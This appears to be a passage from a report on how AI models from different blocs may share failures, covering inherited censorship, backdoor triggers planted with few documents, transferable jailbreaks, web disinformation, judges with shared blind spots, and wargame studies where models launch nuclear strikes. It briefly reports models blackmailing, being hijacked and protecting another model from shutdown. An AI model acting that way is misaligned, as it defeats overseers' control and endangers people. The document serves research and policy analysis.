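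### Japanese models that kept Chinese positions

Ito and Takaguchi found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Chinese bases by July 2025. Together, these models had about 133,500 downloads, a tiny fraction of Qwen's. The researchers tested four of them, which they did not name, along with 17 Chinese models and four Llama models. They used 300 questions about overthrowing the government, harming national security and splitting the country, taken from a test set written by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They asked in Chinese and counted phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model".

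All four derivatives came from Qwen, so Qwen's own average, which follows from the published figures, is a better yardstick than the 40.7% average for all the Chinese models:

| Model | Refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| Nine Qwen models | 54% on average, from 30% to 67% |
| Japanese derivatives A and B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11% |
| Japanese derivative D | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21% |
| Three other Llama models | 0% to 1.3% |

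The derivatives refused 11.7% of the questions on average, so most of the refusals were gone. Refusals also don't necessarily reflect Chinese politics. Many of the questions asked for help with something dishonest, such as spreading false information to support Uyghur independence, and the American model Llama 2 13B refused more often than derivative C.

The wording of some answers is stronger evidence of inheritance. Derivative C called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and derivative D described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company is unlikely to have trained its model to write this. The phrase count misses answers like C's, which neither refuse nor hedge. R1dacted found that 97% of R1's censored answers were official-sounding statements of this kind and 3% were refusals, so the rates for C and D may understate how much censorship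 they inherited.

Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why A and B refused nothing, since the three companies behind the four models had further pretrained all of them on Japanese text. One possibility is that A and B were built from pretrained versions of Qwen and the other two from chat versions. The study asked no questions in Japanese, so it doesn't show what Japanese users would see. Chinese models usually censor less in languages other than Chinese. R1dacted tested translations of its questions and found that R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

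Some of the 19 models appear as "domestic base models" in a Japanese economy ministry project. Ito and Takaguchi advise caution with that label, which could mislead a ministry that wants a model free of foreign political rules.

### Questions about other countries

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, suggests that these positions can matter even to a company that never expects questions about China. In April 2026, CEIAS put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, minorities and the war in Ukraine. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much irrelevant material about China it contained. A score of 2 meant that China had largely displaced the country in question, and a 3 meant that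 the answer barely mentioned that country and resembled official rhetoric.

These are the shares of answers that scored 2 or 3. The Taiwan column covers all 40 questions, including those about food:

| Model | Ten most affected topics, English | Ten most affected topics, Mandarin | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
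| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi wrote a sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The topic of a question affected the answers, but a country's relations with China made no visible difference. The models answered questions about cuisine, geography and education normally except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan belongs to China. A travel company such as Airbnb has reason to check whether its customised Qwen models still do this.

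*What a Model Refuses* found that Chinese models treat China differently from other places. This doesn't contradict CEIAS, because the paper measured refusals and CEIAS measured official rhetoric in answers. A model could help with a petition in Estonia and still repeat Beijing's official rhetoric when asked about Estonian human rights.

The CEIAS figures are less certain than they look. CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language and tested no American or European models for comparison. The highest English rates were for questions about other countries' policies on Taiwan, where a good answer has to discuss China and the scorer had to judge how much discussion was excessive. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. Finally, it tested the developers' own models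 rather than derivatives, so the rates show only what a derivative might inherit.

### Retraining R1 to remove censorship

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to retrain the model. It released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. R1 1776 censored none of its answers to the R1dacted team's 10,030 questions. Perplexity reported that the new model reasoned as well as R1.

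However, R1 1776 was not always more accurate. R1dacted got the original R1 to answer the same questions in full, then had two OpenAI models judge which answer was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The original evidently contained a good deal of information about the topics it avoided, and retraining may have made the model more likely to answer without adding to that information. An ordinary user would still learn more from R1 1776, because the original normally answers such questions with an official statement.

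Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version refused none of the sensitive topics at full precision. But a compressed copy, which stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, refused ten groups of them and again declined to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. Companies compress models this way to make them cheaper to run. Perplexity had checked the uncompressed model but was serving a compressed one to customers. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

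Rounding may explain the relapse. Suppose retraining moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.504, but the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01. Both values become 0.50, and the change disappears. If retraining works through many such small changes, compression can undo much of it while leaving the larger effects of earlier training in place. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their result shows that a company has to test the exact version it will deploy.

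### One flaw in many descendants

All 19 Japanese models contain Qwen's parameters. Three of them also draw on DeepSeek, but they do so through models derived from R1 that are themselves built on Qwen. A Japanese buyer who spread the risk across these six companies would still depend on Alibaba's base. If that base had a serious flaw, every supplier might have inherited it.

The worst case is a deliberately planted flaw. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, cited research in which as few as 250 training documents gave a model a hidden trigger, a phrase that changes its behaviour. A company that builds on such a model would not know which phrase to test. In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted triggers in their own models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them.

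The closest thing to this in a Chinese model may be an unintended side effect of political training. According to CEIAS, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and that mentioning a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet made severe flaws up to 50% more likely. A 50% increase would raise a rate of 19% to about 28%. A software company that builds on R1 could miss this problem in its own version, because ordinary coding tests would not mention such subjects.

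On the other hand, outsiders can inspect and repair open weights. Perplexity could retrain R1 without DeepSeek's permission, and Rager and colleagues could find the fault in Perplexity's repair because they could run both versions. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this with the weights of GPT-5.5 or Claude. But repairing one derivative doesn't fix the others. Perplexity's work on R1 left Lightblue's model unchanged, and each company that has downloaded a flawed base must learn of the flaw and retrain or replace its own copy. The developer of a closed model can correct it for all customers at once, if it notices the problem and wants to fix it.

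Using several base models limits the damage from any one of them. DoorDash already runs 25 Chinese model families, and the supply is growing. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has begun releasing weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. But a buyer can spread its risk only if it knows which base model each product uses. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). This seems more useful than their proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, because it would also reveal when several American or European products share one American base model.

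## When likeness becomes a shared vulnerability

A bank that adds a second model from another bloc is buying protection against the first model's failures. How much it gets depends on how often each model fails and how closely the failures coincide. The chance that both models fail on the same case is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. ρ is the correlation between the failures, with each case counted as 1 if a model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. Independent failures have a ρ of 0. If each model fails 5% of the time, the first term is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and the square root is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which gives:

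| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| The second fails when the first has failed | 5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |

With a ρ of 0.5, joint failures are about ten times as common as with independent models, and the second model catches fewer than half of the first one's errors. Correlation multiplies joint failures even more when failures are rare. If each model failed only 1% of the time, a ρ of 0.5 would make joint failures about 50 times as common.

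A backup model can be useless even when ρ is fairly low. In the earlier example of the fraudulent emails, model B got 20 emails wrong, including all 10 that A got wrong, but ρ is only 0.67 because it can reach 1 only if both models fail equally often. The main studies of shared mistakes report error agreement or similar scores, not ρ for pairs of Chinese and American models, so the ρ of 0.5 is only an illustration.

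### The theory of monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. Suppose two employers hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with its own recruiters or with a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Each employer may do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both switch, both overlook the same people, and their combined hires can be worse than if both had kept their own recruiters.

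In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring the effect by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For the two models with a ρ of 0.5, that ratio is 10.5. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) interpret the 2022 results as support for the idea that shared components, such as a common base model, make these shared failures more likely.

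Using different companies' models doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so every firm was right to reject them. The simulation included no Chinese models, so it can't show whether adding a Chinese supplier would help.

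Cohen and colleagues asked whether developers can avoid joint failures if they all train on the same data. Their answer depends on why a model fails. If an error comes from randomness in training, such as the random numbers it starts from, another run on the same data may get the case right. For certain training methods, they prove that the probability of every run failing on a given case shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

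Other errors come from gaps in the data, which retraining on the same data doesn't fix. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, and the other cases give no clue about it. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no cases from that group, and every model trained on that sample may fail on the group. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4,600 cases, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail.

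The proof covers simple yes-or-no classifiers trained on one dataset, while DeepSeek, OpenAI and Mistral each filter the web differently and add their own data. Still, it suggests that a foreign supplier can help with gaps in one company's data but not with gaps in the web itself.

### Attacks that carry over

A single cause could affect models from several blocs in at least four ways. The most obvious is a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer more often between models with similar internal representations. They tested 20 open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, so the finding covers American and Chinese models but no European ones, and none newer than 2024. They also describe this transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict.

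The idea that one attack would work against the current products of all three blocs is conjecture. On ActBench, hijacking succeeded about nine times as often against some models as against others. A single attack is more likely to work across models built on the same open weights, because they share most of their parameters.

### False text on the shared web

Someone could also plant falsehoods on the web for developers everywhere to collect. A Russian network of websites called Pravda may be trying to do this. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots, including those of Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reported that they repeated the network's arguments a third of the time.

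A later study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal found much less repetition of disinformation. Researchers in Manchester and Bern gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The UTS article also describes an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts, one of which claimed that President Zelensky had banned Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

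The choice of questions could explain much of this difference. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research institute ISD, describes attempts to exploit "data voids", topics on which a search finds few legitimate sources. A chatbot asked about an obscure false claim may find only the sites that made it up, while a question about a well-known event brings up plenty of reliable reporting. The investigation looked at Russian state media in answers from DeepSeek and three American chatbots.

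Together these audits cover all three blocs, but no single audit does. An average of one third doesn't show that the chatbots repeated the same claims, which is what a joint failure would require. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page can mislead two of them even if their models have nothing in common. A company can fix that quickly by blocking the site. A falsehood in the training text is harder to remove, and Waight and colleagues' experiment training Llama 2 on Chinese state media suggests that such text can change a model's answers. But it is conjecture that a campaign to plant falsehoods has changed commercial models in several blocs this way.

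### A checker with the same blind spot

A company might have an American model check a Chinese model's work, or the reverse. If both models would make the same mistake, the checker approves it. In Kim and colleagues' exam data, models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They also underrated more accurate models because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

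In the study by Goel and colleagues, judge models from 2024, made in all three blocs, favoured models similar to themselves. The marks a judge gave other models correlated with their similarity to it at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another and deserve high marks, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

The judges in that study had no answer key and had to rely on their training. A checker that can run the code or look up the law has another way to detect an error, so a shared blind spot should matter less. The studies also tested exam questions. No one has shown that a foreign checker let through a serious error in a bank or a ministry because it resembled the model it was checking.

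A checker may also fail despite recognizing the problem. In the Berkeley experiments, both Chinese and American models sometimes protected another model from being shut down, so using a checker from the other country would not reliably prevent this.

### Advisers to rival governments

The most serious possibility is that rival governments consult different models in a crisis and get the same bad advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study from 2024, tested only American models. All of them escalated in simulated conflicts, even in neutral scenarios, though GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did so less than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

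*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, extended the comparison to China and Europe. It used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects a border treaty and can either accept the border or send in troops. The researchers put different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, and seven models from 2024 answered them in English.

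The models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were the most escalatory, and GPT-4o was the least. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 70B chose force much less often than the 8B version, and the gap was 26 percentage points when the models had three options. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, from April 2025, added DeepSeek-V3, which behaved much like Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

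The models therefore did not divide along national lines. CSIS still emphasised the Chinese models in a May 2026 article, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. The article reports that Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, but adds that Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory.

All the models shared a bias towards giving more hawkish advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. When given two options, Qwen2, Gemini and the small Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while no model did so for China, India or Russia. If Washington and Beijing both relied on such models, this bias would push American policy further towards force than Chinese policy, whichever country's model each government used.

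The evidence on nuclear weapons is less consistent. In a follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, according to CSIS. DeepSeek and Qwen recommended threatening to use them about 20% of the time, more often than the other models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that eight frontier models nearly always avoided nuclear use, though they chose threats far more often. It also found that answers often changed from run to run, so a single answer is weak evidence of how a model usually responds.

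Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got much more alarming results with models from all three blocs. Each model advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival did not. In the scenario shown here, Alpha was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary. Each rate comes from about 30 runs:

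| Model | Developer's bloc | Launched, English prompt | Launched, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | United States | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | United States | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 100% | 87% |
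| Qwen3-Max | China | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Europe | 100% | 100% |

When prompted in English, GPT-5.2, both Chinese models and Mistral's model launched a nuclear strike every time. This is the most direct evidence that models from all three blocs can make the same terrible choice. But in the prompt, Touchent called the exercise an academic game, said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and never mentioned civilians. Under those rules a launch removed all risk, so the models may have been playing the game as instructed. Touchent used this framing because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

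Language made a large difference for some models. In a separate test with an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Two governments that use the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice. Touchent did not test Chinese.

Advisers that share a tendency to escalate could also provoke each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. All three models are American, so the study offers no comparison between countries.

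The options included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Two advisers that refuse to concede and tend to escalate when threatened could turn a minor dispute into a war, even if each one's advice looked reasonable on its own. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

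*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Qwen with students who had the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 with the students included, so they were only slightly more like one another than like the students. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral formed a cluster, while Qwen and Grok tended to differ from it. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, as did the students.

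*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested four American models, three Chinese models and Mistral Large 3 in a simulation of the Greenland dispute. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and the average rate of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. Across all the English games, the rate ranged from 8.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7% for Kimi K2.6. The Chinese models had a somewhat different profile from the others.

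These figures may be unreliable because some of the games contain output from a mock program instead of real models. Adl and Williams therefore rely on the English games, but they classify 317 of those 2,572 games as mock and 70 as uncertain.

In the simulations, models from all three blocs can escalate under similar prompts, but this doesn't show that two governments' AI advisers would misjudge the same real crisis. Governments may use specially trained versions that no outsider has tested, and officials can ignore the advice.

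### Reasons to expect less correlation

Much of the behavioural evidence points to differences between developers. Claude and DeepSeek models were at opposite extremes in the hijacking and blackmail tests, and models from the same country often differed widely. A single cause is less likely to make several products fail if their developers have trained them to resist different things.

Products also differ more than the models inside them, as Kimi K3's two sets of blackmail scores suggest. Two banks that use the same model could have different filters, permissions and human checks, so an attack that succeeds at one may fail at the other.

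An average correlation is also weak evidence of whether two models will fail together on the cases that matter most. Suppose two models sort 10,000 emails, each gets 5% wrong and ρ is 0.5. They will share about 260 errors. If ten of the emails could each cost the bank a million euros, the shared errors might include all ten or none of them. A correlation measured on exam questions is even weaker evidence.

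Likeness also has benefits. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that complies. If two models each wrongly comply with 5% of such requests, at least one will comply with 9.75% of them if their failures are independent, but with only 7.4% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. A government worried about terrorists should therefore want models to refuse the same requests, while a bank that needs a backup should want them to fail on different cases. The benefit is smaller if people can download an open model and remove its refusals.

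Monoculture may also help some people in hiring. Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that it can benefit applicants on average, because those the common model rates highly get several offers and can choose among them.

Similar advisers might also understand each other better. In one of Payne's games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces on the last turn because it had shown restraint until then. Instead, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. A more similar opponent might have been easier to predict, but in Payne's tournament each model played only one game against a copy of itself, which is too few to tell.

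Finally, likeness makes joint testing easier. The American and British institutes could run the same cyberattack tests on Kimi K3 and on American models, and testers who find a weakness in one model know where to look in the others.

### Choosing suppliers by their errors

A buyer who wants an independent backup should measure how often the candidates fail together, not rely on the developers' nationality. The best choice may even be a less accurate model. Suppose the bank's first model fails 5% of the time and it has two candidates for a backup:

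| Backup | Its failure rate | ρ with the first model | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but similar | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Less accurate but different | 10% | 0.1 | 1.2% |

The second backup fails twice as often as the first but leads to fewer than half as many joint failures. It will also raise more false alarms, which the bank's staff must resolve.

The bank can test this on its own data. Among 1,000 emails with known answers, two models that each fail 5% of the time should share two or three errors if their errors are independent and about 26 if ρ is 0.5, a difference that is easy to see. If each fails only 1% of the time, the expected counts are 0.1 and 5, so the bank would need a larger test. It should repeat the test after every major update, since versions from the same developer can differ greatly.

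This remedy has the best experimental support, although the measured gain is modest. In Tieman and Markou's test, groups of models chosen for their dissimilar replies made about a tenth fewer errors than groups whose members were individually just as accurate. The test used benchmark questions, not attacks or crises. Developers could make such comparisons easier by publishing their models' answers to each test question along with the total score, as Goel and colleagues recommend.

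### Testing across blocs

CSIS proposes that the United States and China require specialised testing of any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The tests would cover flaws such as a bias towards escalation, and neither government would have to share model weights or classified data.

Crisis simulations show that such tests can find both problems and possible fixes. In the Greenland games, a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination lowered the escalation rate to 10.9%, almost the same as the rate without the threat of a takeover. Touchent's results suggest that the tests should use the languages in which officials and models will work. But there is no evidence yet that joint testing has made joint failures less common.

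It is also hard to base a binding agreement on testing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government could also submit one version of a model for testing and use another. Voluntary tests still seem worthwhile, because each government has its own reasons to find out whether the model advising it recommends reckless actions.

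### Sharing incident reports

CSIS also wants the two governments to have a standing channel for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. The governments have already cooperated a little on AI. They began a formal dialogue in 2023 and announced in 2024 that humans would keep authority over nuclear launches.

The argument for a channel rests mostly on the usefulness of crisis communication in general. Payne's games illustrate what a channel might prevent. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to that model. Both times GPT-5.2 started a full nuclear war, such an accident had escalated its already extreme choice. A channel would give leaders a chance to explain such an error, though the other side might not believe them.

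Failure reports become more useful to companies as their models become more alike, because a failure in one model is a warning about the others. But a detailed report can also help attackers, and companies may not want to reveal their weaknesses to rivals. A report could name the type of failure and the base model but leave out the attack. If the flaw were in Qwen, the Japanese and American companies that build on it would then know to check their own versions.
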